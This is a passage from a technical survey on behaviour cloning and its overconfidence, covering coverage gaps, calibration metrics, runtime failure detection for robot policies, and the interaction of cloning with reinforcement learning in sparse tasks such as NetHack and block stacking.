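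*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) provides some independent support for using several networks. It compares actions sampled from one robot policy with actions from three policies trained separately on the same data. The single policy's actions cluster tightly, while the three policies' combined actions spread much more widely. The single policy was therefore more certain than the data required, since other training runs on the same data produced different actions.

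### How well it works on robots

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested PostBC against ordinary cloning and against cloning with the same amount of noise in every state. They limited the number of demonstrations to leave room for improvement. In one test they ran each policy on a task, trained a network on the successes and failures to score actions, and had the robot sample several actions at each step and carry out the one with the highest score. The table gives average success on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark.

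| Training | Cloned policy alone | After 1,000 rollouts | After 2,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Uniform noise | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| PostBC | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

Uniform noise produced much of the gain here, despite its poor guarantee. The differences were smaller on three tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic. In fitting a square nut onto a peg, PostBC reached 56.8% success after 2,000 rollouts and ordinary cloning reached 54.4%, a difference within the margin of error. In moving a can, uniform noise did slightly better than PostBC after 1,000 rollouts. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PostBC often needed about half as many samples as ordinary cloning to reach 75% success on these tasks.

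In a test on a real robot arm, PostBC and ordinary cloning both learned from ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 rollouts, PostBC succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and ordinary cloning in five. At picking up a banana, which the demonstrations didn't include, PostBC scored 16 and ordinary cloning 10, a difference that could be chance.

A further experiment, on a simulated lifting task, complicates the explanation. It used one policy to collect the rollouts and another to propose the actions for scoring.

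| Policy that collected the rollouts | Policy that proposed the actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | Ordinary cloning | 68.1% |
| Ordinary cloning | PostBC | 82.7% |
| PostBC | Ordinary cloning | 29.4% |
| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3% |

PostBC helped by providing a wider range of actions to choose from at the end. Its rollouts were no more useful than ordinary cloning's, so the benefit did not come from trying actions that ordinary cloning never tries. At least on this task, ordinary cloning's rollouts already contained enough information to recognise good actions, but its narrow policy hardly ever produced them.

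PostBC helps less when the right action is far from anything the clone would do. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, object that drawing new noise at every step makes a robot dither instead of trying a different plan. When they tested policies on moving a cube from starting positions outside the training data, ordinary cloning and PostBC failed in every rollout, however many were run. Most small variations on a wrong movement are also wrong, and networks trained on copies of the same dataset can share the same gap.

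The paper's own method adds noise to the policy's inputs during training. A little noise blurs the difference between similar situations, so the policy reuses whole movements from one in another. With maximum noise, the policy produces each action at its overall frequency in the expert data, as it would with a blank camera image. Reinforcement learning then sets the amount of input noise at each step.

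In one real-robot task, the robot was supposed to put a sausage in a pot, but the cloned policy reached for a carrot almost every time. With the new method, the robot learned to use a lot of noise while reaching and less once it was holding something. Success on three such tasks became almost perfect within an hour of practice on each. Hong and colleagues didn't run PostBC on the real robots, and they warn that a wider range of actions can be unsafe without a separate filter.

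### Longer training can solve fewer problems

Some of the clearest measurements of the harm from overconfidence come from language models, because sampling thousands of answers from them takes little compute. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 maths problems with log loss, using only the final answers. They then measured how many of 500 new problems it solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

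| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. This takes at least two problems, because on a single problem a higher chance of the right answer helps at any number of attempts. Suppose one model always solves the first problem and never the second, while another has a 10% chance of solving either problem on each attempt. The first model solves half the problems however many attempts it gets. The second solves an average of 10% with one attempt, overtakes the first at seven, and eventually solves both.

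The fine-tuned model moved towards the first pattern. Its confidence in its top answer kept rising, although only a small share of its most confident answers were right. Easy training problems were part of the cause. By the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones was already reducing success over many attempts.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose a loss that stops rewarding confidence once it is high enough for the planned number of attempts. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer and $N$ the number of attempts, the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt is right:

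$$-\log\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

For very small $p$, this loss pushes the probability up about as hard as log loss does. With $N = 256$ and $p = 0.05$, it pushes only 0.003% as hard as log loss, because at least one of the 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed already. Models trained this way were less overconfident and did better on maths benchmarks when they could make many attempts. A robot on a ledge has only one attempt, and with $N = 1$ this loss is the same as ordinary log loss.

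Robot policies show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) used behaviour cloning to train policies on five simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and also trained a larger model on 65 household tasks. They ran each policy many times from each starting position and recorded whether any run succeeded. As training went on, the share of starting positions with at least one success peaked and then fell, while the average success rate was still rising or had levelled off. The policies became more reliable from easy starting positions but lost their occasional successes from hard ones.

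To see whether this affected further training, Sun and colleagues compared the final policy with an earlier version that had similar average success but solved more starting positions when given many tries. They collected the same number of rollouts from each, added the successful ones to the demonstrations and trained new policies. In a threading task, the new policy succeeded 37.1% of the time if the rollouts came from the earlier version and 32.1% if they came from the final one. In a task of putting away a mug, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%. Reinforcement learning also achieved more when it started from the earlier version.

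They traced the decline to overfitting. As training went on, two policies trained on separate sets of 200 threading demonstrations first responded more similarly to new images, then less similarly. The certainty each policy gained late in training therefore depended partly on which demonstrations happened to be in its training set.

In these tests, PostBC kept success over ten tries higher than ordinary cloning did, but it reduced single-try success in some tasks, which it had not done in Wagenmaker and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the disturbed actions no longer suit their paired images. They instead train a second model to generate new images and actions together, and use these for half of the policy's training. This kept success over ten tries from declining, and single-try success was at least as high as with ordinary cloning.

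### Why log loss can miss the problem

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain how log loss can improve while success over many attempts gets worse. They consider complete answers instead of single actions. Let $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the process that produced the training data, and let $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability. Their *coverage profile* is

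$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $y$ is drawn from $\pi^*$. This is the share of the expert's answers that are at least $N$ times rarer in the model, so a *low* value is good. Log loss, apart from a constant, is the average logarithm of the same ratio. The average can fall because common answers become slightly likelier, even as a few rare ones become practically impossible. In an experiment with small models on a graph-reasoning task, the average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was the better predictor of success over many attempts.

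Their main theorem is more encouraging for cloning. If the model class contains the expert's policy, the model with the lowest log loss has good coverage with less data than it takes to bring the log loss close to ideal. The three-action example is consistent with this, even though cloning excluded every action that earned a reward. The expert took those actions only 4% of the time, so $\text{Cov}_N$ is 4% for every $N$, which is low enough to count as good coverage.

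The harm from uncovered answers depends on how common the right answers are in the data. If 10% of the expert's answers are right, leaving 1% of all answers uncovered can reduce success by up to 10 percentage points. In the three-action example, 2% are right and 4% are uncovered, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Log loss preserves most of the expert's behaviour, but the danger is greatest when the valuable behaviour is a small part of it.

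### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

If a cloned policy can be too certain to improve, a high score after fine-tuning could be a poor predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a small set of examples many times gave language models higher scores on maths tests after fine-tuning, but worse results after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Neither finding shows that overconfidence is the cause. Repetition, for example, also reduces the variety of what a model learns.

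Skipping the cloning stage doesn't solve the problem either. In the same 2026 experiments, every form of fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning alone, even fine-tuning on only eight examples with the right format but corrupted content. A model has to produce answers in a usable form before it can get any reward.

Other results conflict. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which several ways of combining the two stages did worse than reinforcement learning alone. It also cites a study that traced some reported advantages over the usual order, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, to software bugs. The usual order did best once the bugs were fixed. The survey also reports that early versions of a fine-tuned model make better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones, as Sun and colleagues found with robots.

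## Detecting gaps and misplaced confidence

The usual test of a supervised model is to train it on part of the data and measure its loss on the held-out rest. This works poorly for a cloned policy because the held-out demonstrations come from the same expert and share the same gaps. No key-and-door demonstration shows the robot at the locked door without the key, so the held-out ones can't test what the policy does there.

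### Low loss, failed rollouts

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, used 12 to 200 demonstrations to train four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 rollouts on a real arm. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. This reversal arose partly because the held-out test scored some policies over more future steps than others. But the diffusion policies trained on unedited recordings, which had the lowest error of all, succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

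In 96% of the rollouts with these diffusion policies, the arm never moved from its resting position. The recordings began shortly before the expert moved, and in those frames the correct action is to hold still. Because the expert always moved eventually, no held-out recording can show an arm that never moves. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, although the held-out scores did not predict an improvement. Lighting was another hidden gap, since the same policies started moving in 2 of 50 rollouts in a dim room and 16 of 50 in a brighter one.

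Held-out loss can also be a bad guide to when to stop training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), Kripner and Straka trained a simulated arm to move a chess king. With 100 demonstrations, the loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded. The loss then more than doubled while success rose to 10%. In one task in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the policy with the lowest held-out loss succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best policy. Adding more held-out data did not make the loss a better guide.

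Average error over all steps is an imperfect predictor of a policy's success, partly because it gives little weight to the few steps that decide the outcome. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, used an AI agent to find the decisive moments in each recording, such as a grasp, and measured error only there, after allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 policies, the rank correlation between error and success improved from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 is ideal. On tasks absent from the training data, it improved from −0.36 to −0.69, but this test used demonstrations of those tasks, so someone had to know what was missing and record it.

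### Checks that separate the failures

Rollouts can expose gaps that held-out data miss, but an overall success rate may hide them. If 90 test rollouts start in the west room and 10 in the east room, a robot that always fails from the east room can still score 90%. Testing each starting region equally often and reporting its success rate separately avoids hiding such failures.

Cowling measured the success rate at ten ball positions. The easiest position was 9 mm from the nearest ball position in the smallest training set and had a success rate of 45%. The hardest was 60 mm away and had a success rate of 22%. But the ball in the hardest position was also partly out of the camera's view, so distance may not have been the cause. Testing by region also takes many rollouts, since a success rate estimated from only ten is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

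Comparing action frequencies in rollouts and demonstrations can show which action has disappeared. Suppose the expert picks up the key once and opens the door once in every episode. If 100 rollouts contain 100 pick-ups and no openings, the robot is failing after it picks up the key. But totals can mislead, because a robot that never gets the key has no chance to open the door properly. It is better to look at moments when the action is due, as Kanervisto and colleagues did when their *Minecraft* agents had the materials for a pickaxe. For a car that keeps braking, it is useful to compare how often the car and the expert repeat their previous action.

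Another check is to measure the policy's loss on states it reaches itself, which requires an expert to label those states, as in DAgger. If a policy chooses the wrong action in 1% of the expert's states and 30% of its own, the likely problem is compounding error. If it is wrong in 20% of both, it probably hasn't learned the demonstrated behaviour, or its inputs don't distinguish the relevant states. Even if both error rates are low, the policy may still make a rare mistake that ruins the episode.

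Measuring how far the clone's states drift from the expert's takes less work because it needs no new labels. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured this drift in language models that had learned software tasks by cloning a stronger model. It turned the history at each step into a vector and compared the clone's vectors with the expert's. The distance grew throughout the episode, while random subsets of the expert's own episodes stayed close together. Drift alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, since a new state may be harmless.

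Comparing a policy's entropy in familiar and deliberately unfamiliar states can reveal overconfidence. Low entropy is reasonable at the key, where the expert always does the same thing. If entropy is just as low when a tester places the robot at the door without the key, the policy's confidence doesn't depend on having expert data for that situation. But the tester has to think of the situation first. During an ordinary rollout, low entropy doesn't distinguish a correct policy from a confidently wrong one.

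### Expected calibration error

Comparing confidence with outcomes shows whether the confidence is justified. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $N$ rollouts into groups with similar confidence and measures the average gap between confidence and success:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of rollouts in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that succeeded and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a robot is 90% confident in 50 rollouts and succeeds in 40 of them, and is 70% confident in another 50 and succeeds in 25. Confidence exceeds the success rate by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.15.

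Confidence can have a low ECE even if it doesn't separate likely successes from likely failures. The robot in this example succeeds in 65 of 100 rollouts, so reporting 65% every time would give an ECE of zero. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), is lower when calibrated confidence also separates the two. It is 0.228 for a constant 65%, and 0.205 if the robot reports the correct 80% and 50% for the two groups.

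### Confidence in vision-language-action models

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* measured expected calibration error (ECE) for four models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. These models build each action from tokens, and the study defined a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens it chose before the robot first moved. It tested 22 combinations of models and task groups, with 500 simulated rollouts for each.

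For two models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE tended to be lower where success was higher. OpenVLA had an ECE of 0.06 on a group of tasks with 88% success and 0.38 on a group with 53%. The other two models showed no clear pattern; one of them, NORA, had an ECE of 0.07 at 88% success but 0.21 at 96%. Because NORA failed only 4% of the time in the latter group, overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that 0.21, and the rest must come from confidence that was too low.

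The study also tested a *prompt ensemble*, which averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction while the robot still acts on the original. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on one group of tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on another, but made much less difference for the other models. OpenVLA's Brier score on the first group fell only from 0.150 to 0.145, so the ensemble mainly corrected the level of confidence and did little to separate successes from failures.

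Calibration also differed by up to a factor of two between parts of an action, such as moving the gripper and turning the wrist. *Platt scaling* corrects a confidence $p$ by replacing it with

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha p+\beta)}}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from rollouts with known outcomes. In some cases, fitting a separate pair for each part of the action and then averaging reduced ECE by almost 20% compared with fitting one pair to the overall confidence. This made the confidence more accurate but didn't prevent any failures, because the robot's actions stayed the same.

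In the rollouts the study followed over time, confidence was most informative roughly halfway through the task. Near the end, it was often high even in failed runs, because a policy can assign high confidence to its next movement after success has become impossible. All the tests used simulated tasks that resembled the training data, so they provide little evidence about confidence in situations the demonstrations omit.

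### Disagreement between policies

To stop before it fails, a robot needs a warning signal during the rollout. One option is to train $K$ policies separately and measure how much their actions differ:

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert a_k(s) - \bar{a}(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $a_k(s)$ is the action of policy $k$ and $\bar{a}(s)$ is the average. If three policies steer 29, 30 and 31 degrees, $u$ is about 0.7. If they steer −20, 5 and 45 degrees, it is about 717. Disagreement can be high when nothing is wrong, for example if some policies pass the pillar on the left and others on the right. Policies trained on the same demonstrations may also all make the same mistake, such as trying to open the locked door without the key, and then $u$ is low.

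The robot also needs a threshold for stopping. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) describe an earlier system that set this threshold from the average disagreement just before a person took over. They instead train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. If several steps in a row look unlike the expert's, the robot stops and asks a person whether it was about to fail. The system uses the answers to adjust how sensitive later warnings are.

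In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) detect unfamiliar observations by training a network to match the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data. On new data, the two outputs tend to differ. They cite earlier work in which this method detected unfamiliar data better than an ensemble. Their alarm also requires high entropy among actions sampled from the policy. In one version, requiring both signals caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful rollouts. Accepting either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. However, a confidently wrong policy has low entropy, so it may never trigger an alarm that requires both signals.

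### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from past successes, with a limit on false alarms. Run the policy until there are $n$ successful rollouts, and record the highest warning score in each. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of the } n \text{ scores}$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. With 50 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 46th smallest score. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 5 in 51, or 9.8%. With only ten rollouts, $\alpha = 0.05$ would require the 11th smallest of ten scores, so no finite threshold can provide that guarantee.

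The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Römer and colleagues set false-alarm limits between 1% and 10%. On average, their alarm with this kind of threshold missed 41% of failures and flagged 13% of successes. The false-alarm rate could exceed the limit because the tests included successful rollouts in changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a vision-language model to dismiss unusual but harmless events.

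*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) shows that changed conditions can badly affect a failure detector. It tests SAFE, an existing detector that estimates risk from a policy's internal activity and sets a conformal threshold. Performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For one real-robot policy, SAFE scored 0.41, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Adding rollouts with clutter and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. For another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. The added rollouts don't restore the conformal guarantee for changes that nobody anticipated.

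### Rewind-IL

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines failure detection with a way to recover. Its warning score, TIDE, is for policies that predict several actions ahead. At each step, it measures the squared difference between the new plan and the previous one over the time steps both cover. A sudden change of plan suggests that something unexpected has happened. The robot then returns to an earlier safe point, such as just after a grasp, and tries again. A vision-language model finds these safe points in the demonstrations before the robot starts work.

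In tests on six real two-armed robot tasks, TIDE detected 92% of failures on average and raised false alarms in 2% of successful rollouts. FAIL-Detect, an earlier method, detected 91% but had a false-alarm rate of 34%. In towel folding, TIDE detected only half the failures. On its own, the policy failed in four to nine of 20 rollouts per task, so the detection rates are probably based on few failures.

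The conformal guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. Zheng and colleagues calculated the threshold from individual video frames instead of whole rollouts, with $\alpha = 0.001$. If each of 1,000 frames had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful rollouts would contain at least one. The measured rate was far lower, probably because high scores cluster in neighbouring frames, but the formula doesn't guarantee such a low rate.

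The recovery tests included rollouts in which a person interfered until part of the task failed. The table gives average success over the six tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each condition.

| System | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect with the same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| TIDE, going back only until the warning clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

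Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. Going back only until the warning cleared left the robot on the path that had led to the failure, so it helped very little.

TIDE can miss a policy that keeps making the same wrong plan. An arm that never leaves its resting position may predict "hold still" at every step, so its plans agree perfectly. A simple time limit would catch that failure. Returning to a checkpoint also can't supply a missing skill, so a robot that has never learned to use an unusual drawer handle may fail on every retry. Zheng and colleagues' simulated tests left out tasks that the original policy rarely completed, such as one with a 6% success rate, because recovery helps only if the policy can succeed from a clean start.

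## Sparse tasks and complex tasks compared

A *sparse* task rewards only completion. *FlashRFCL* (2026), which trains robots from demonstrations and rare rewards, uses a typical definition in which a step earns 1 if it leads to a success state and 0 otherwise. Completion often depends on a few decisive actions, such as picking up a key and opening a door. A *complex* task has many distinct situations and long chains of decisions. The key-and-door task is sparse but simple, while a shooting game that gives a point for every hit is complex but not sparse. Building a tower of six blocks is both if only the finished tower earns a reward.

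A game can be more or less sparse depending on what researchers reward. Winning *NetHack*, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, can take human players more than 50,000 steps, according to *Syllabus* (2024). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that wins are too rare to be a usable reward on their own. Researchers therefore usually reward increases in the game's score, which come from killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. This makes the reward less sparse but leaves the game just as complex.

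### What a sparse reward changes

Behaviour cloning doesn't use the reward, so the same demonstrations produce the same clone whether the task is sparse or not. The reward only determines how much the clone's mistakes lower its return.

A sparse reward increases the loss from mistakes the clone can't recover from and removes the loss from those it recovers from in time. The clone in the earlier example makes a mistake with probability 1% at each step and never recovers. With an equal reward at every step, it lost about 10% of the expert's reward over 20 steps and 37% over 100. If only the final step earns a reward, it loses 18% and 63%, because it no longer earns anything for the steps before the mistake. If the clone instead always recovers with time to spare, and misses only the reward for the step where it made the mistake, it loses 1% of the evenly spread reward and none of the sparse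 one.

Reinforcement learning depends on how often rewards arrive. *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020) tested this in *Lunar Lander*, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The standard version gives a reward at every step. The sparse version adds up the same rewards and gives the total at the end.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm averaged 153 points over its training when it was rewarded at every step, but made practically no progress when the only reward came at the end. The cloned policy, whose training doesn't use rewards, averaged −49. A method that kept the cloning loss during reinforcement learning and took a quarter of each training batch from human demonstrations averaged 262 with rewards at every step, and did about as well with only the final reward. Without the cloning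 loss, its average with rewards at every step fell to −106. These averages come from only three training runs per method, but the differences are large.

Recent results on key-and-door grids also show how hard it is to find a sparse reward by trial and error. In DoorKey-8×8, which *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses as a test, the player has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 2.3% of the time on this grid. Extra rewards for intermediate progress, refined over several rounds, raised this to 97.6%. Training with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states solved a 5×5 grid, but its success rate on the 8×8 grid never exceeded 0.9%.

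These experiments did not test cloning. A demonstration of the same task would show the pick-up and the opening, so a clone wouldn't have to discover them by chance.

### How the loss grows with the horizon

Foster and colleagues apply their theorem on log loss to both kinds of reward. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the upper bounds on lost reward are, up to a constant factor:

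| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |
| Dense rewards ($R=H$) | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |

As before, $R$ is the maximum total reward in an episode, $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. $\lvert\Pi_h\rvert$ is the largest number of policies available for any single step. With *dense* rewards, the model can earn up to 1 at every step.

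The dense row has an extra factor of $H$ only because there is more reward to lose. Dividing each bound by the total available reward gives the same result in both rows, so these bounds give no reason to expect cloning to be worse at sparse tasks. Sharing one policy across steps removes a factor of $H$ from both rows.

With dense rewards, the remaining factor of $H$ is unavoidable in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two possible expert policies in which every learning method can lose reward of order $H/n$, even if it can query the expert and a single wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1.

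If the expert's actions vary, the bounds for a shared policy become $R\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ for sparse rewards and $H\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ for dense ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. If no single action can change the expected reward by more than a small amount $\tilde{\mu}$ in either direction, the main term of the dense bound improves to $\tilde{\mu}\sqrt{H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$. For $H=100$ and $\tilde{\mu}=1$, this reduces the horizon-dependent factor from 100 to 10. Foster and colleagues list no such improvement for sparse rewards.

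They also tested the effect of horizon on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and *BeamRider*, an Atari shooting game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. Each clone started from new random weights but had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the walker's loss relative to the expert was about the same at every horizon. In *BeamRider* the loss fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more state-action pairs.

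However, both tasks give rewards along the way. They count as sparse here only because their total reward stays fixed as the horizon grows. Neither task gets harder over a longer horizon, since walking for 500 steps takes the same skills as walking for 50.

In Foster and colleagues' other two tasks, which reward only the final result, the loss did grow with the horizon. In the first, a car has to avoid obstacles and reach a goal, and the loss grew slightly with distance. In the second, a small language model has to complete a string of brackets, closing them in the right order, and the loss grew much more clearly with the number of brackets to produce. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer problems needing a more complex expert. They roughly measured complexity by the size of the expert network's weights, which grew with the horizon in both tasks and much faster in the bracket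 task. This suggests that longer episodes do harm mainly through the new situations they bring, and that length by itself does little.

### Stacking blocks

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) studied a sparse and increasingly complex task in which a simulated robot arm had to stack blocks into a tower. The first block was already in place, so a tower of two took one pick-and-place movement and a tower of four took three. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. The arm was rewarded only for the finished tower when stacking two or three blocks, but for each correctly placed block when stacking four.

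| Blocks | Cloning | Reinforcement learning | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 65% | 99% |
| 3 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

If each placement had an independent 65% chance of success, cloning would complete 42% of three-block towers. It completed only 1%, so either the placements weren't independent or the larger task made each one harder. Compounding error is a likely cause, because the robot begins the second placement from wherever its own first placement left the arm and blocks.

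Reinforcement learning failed without demonstrations because random movements almost never grasp a block. Starting from a cloned policy didn't help either. The algorithm improves a policy using a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. The critic started untrained, and its poor estimates quickly ruined the cloned policy.

The successful method kept the cloning loss throughout reinforcement learning, but applied it only where the critic rated the expert's action above the policy's own. This let the policy improve on imperfect demonstrations. With a reward only for the finished tower, the method completed just 1% of four-block towers. Starting some practice episodes partway through a demonstration raised this to 54%, because the robot had less left to do before earning a reward. These results come from very few training runs (only two per method for four blocks).

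More recent work on robots also combines demonstrations with practice. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to learn a reward that gives feedback at every step, and uses it to improve the household robot model π0.5. The success rate reached at least 90% on five of six sparse manipulation tasks and did not fall on any of them. The method outperformed reinforcement learning with the original sparse rewards.

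Reinforcement learning can also reduce the harm from missing starting positions, but not remove it. *ExpertGen* (2026) trained a policy to lift a banana using demonstrations from only the left half of the workspace. The cloned policy succeeded 39.2% of the time, about 31 percentage points less than with full coverage. Reinforcement learning raised success to 76.8%, still 23 points less than with full coverage.

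### Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

Reinforcement learning can also destroy skills that a policy already has. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into "close" states, which are easy to reach from the start, and "far" states, which lie beyond them. They describe two situations in which a policy forgets how to act in far states:

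- In a *state coverage gap*, the policy has learned the far states but not the close ones.
- In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy has learned both fairly well, but small errors keep it from reaching the far states often.

Either way, reinforcement learning begins almost entirely in close states. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so changing its behaviour in close states can damage what it learned about far ones.

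*Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 platform game, is a well-known sparse task because its rewards are rare. Its rooms are the same in every game. Wołczyk and colleagues created a state coverage gap by training a policy on Room 7 and later rooms, then making it play from Room 1. They trained this first policy with reinforcement learning rather than cloning, but it resembles a clone whose demonstrations all begin partway through the game.

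As the policy practised the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the policy started reaching Room 7 again, but it never returned to the original level.

*NetHack* is more complex because it generates a new dungeon for every game. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a policy that an earlier project had cloned from AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules. The data contained 115 billion steps, but the clone rarely got past the first level. This is an imperfect cloning gap, since AutoAscend's games included deeper levels.

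To prevent forgetting, Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\right]$$

$\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. In *replay*, the states $s$ come from stored data. In *kickstarting*, they come from the new policy's own rollouts. The results in *NetHack* were:

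| Policy | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Clone before fine-tuning | 5,218 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Clone with ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Clone with fine-tuning and replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Clone with fine-tuning and kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the clone's score by 88%, while kickstarting doubled it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, kickstarting failed completely because it kept the policy close to its original behaviour in the early rooms, where that behaviour was useless. Replay worked because it preserved the policy's behaviour in the later rooms and let it learn the early ones.

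Replay also worked better in one part of *NetHack*, a set of block-pushing puzzles deeper in the dungeon. The stored games included these puzzles, but the policy's own early rollouts didn't, so kickstarting did not preserve the skill well.

The best *NetHack* policy also collected more gold and explored more than the others, but its average depth was still less than three levels. Score can be a poor measure of progress in this game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low, and *MaestroMotif* (2024) found that agents with high scores, including a cloned one, did poorly on navigation and interaction tasks.

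Wołczyk and colleagues tested only one character, the Monk, who is strong from the start without equipment. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) found that two other characters scored much lower. The paper's reinforcement learning method was still improving after 30 billion training samples with all three characters, so the limits of learning from practice in *NetHack* are not yet clear.

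### Shooting games and a table game

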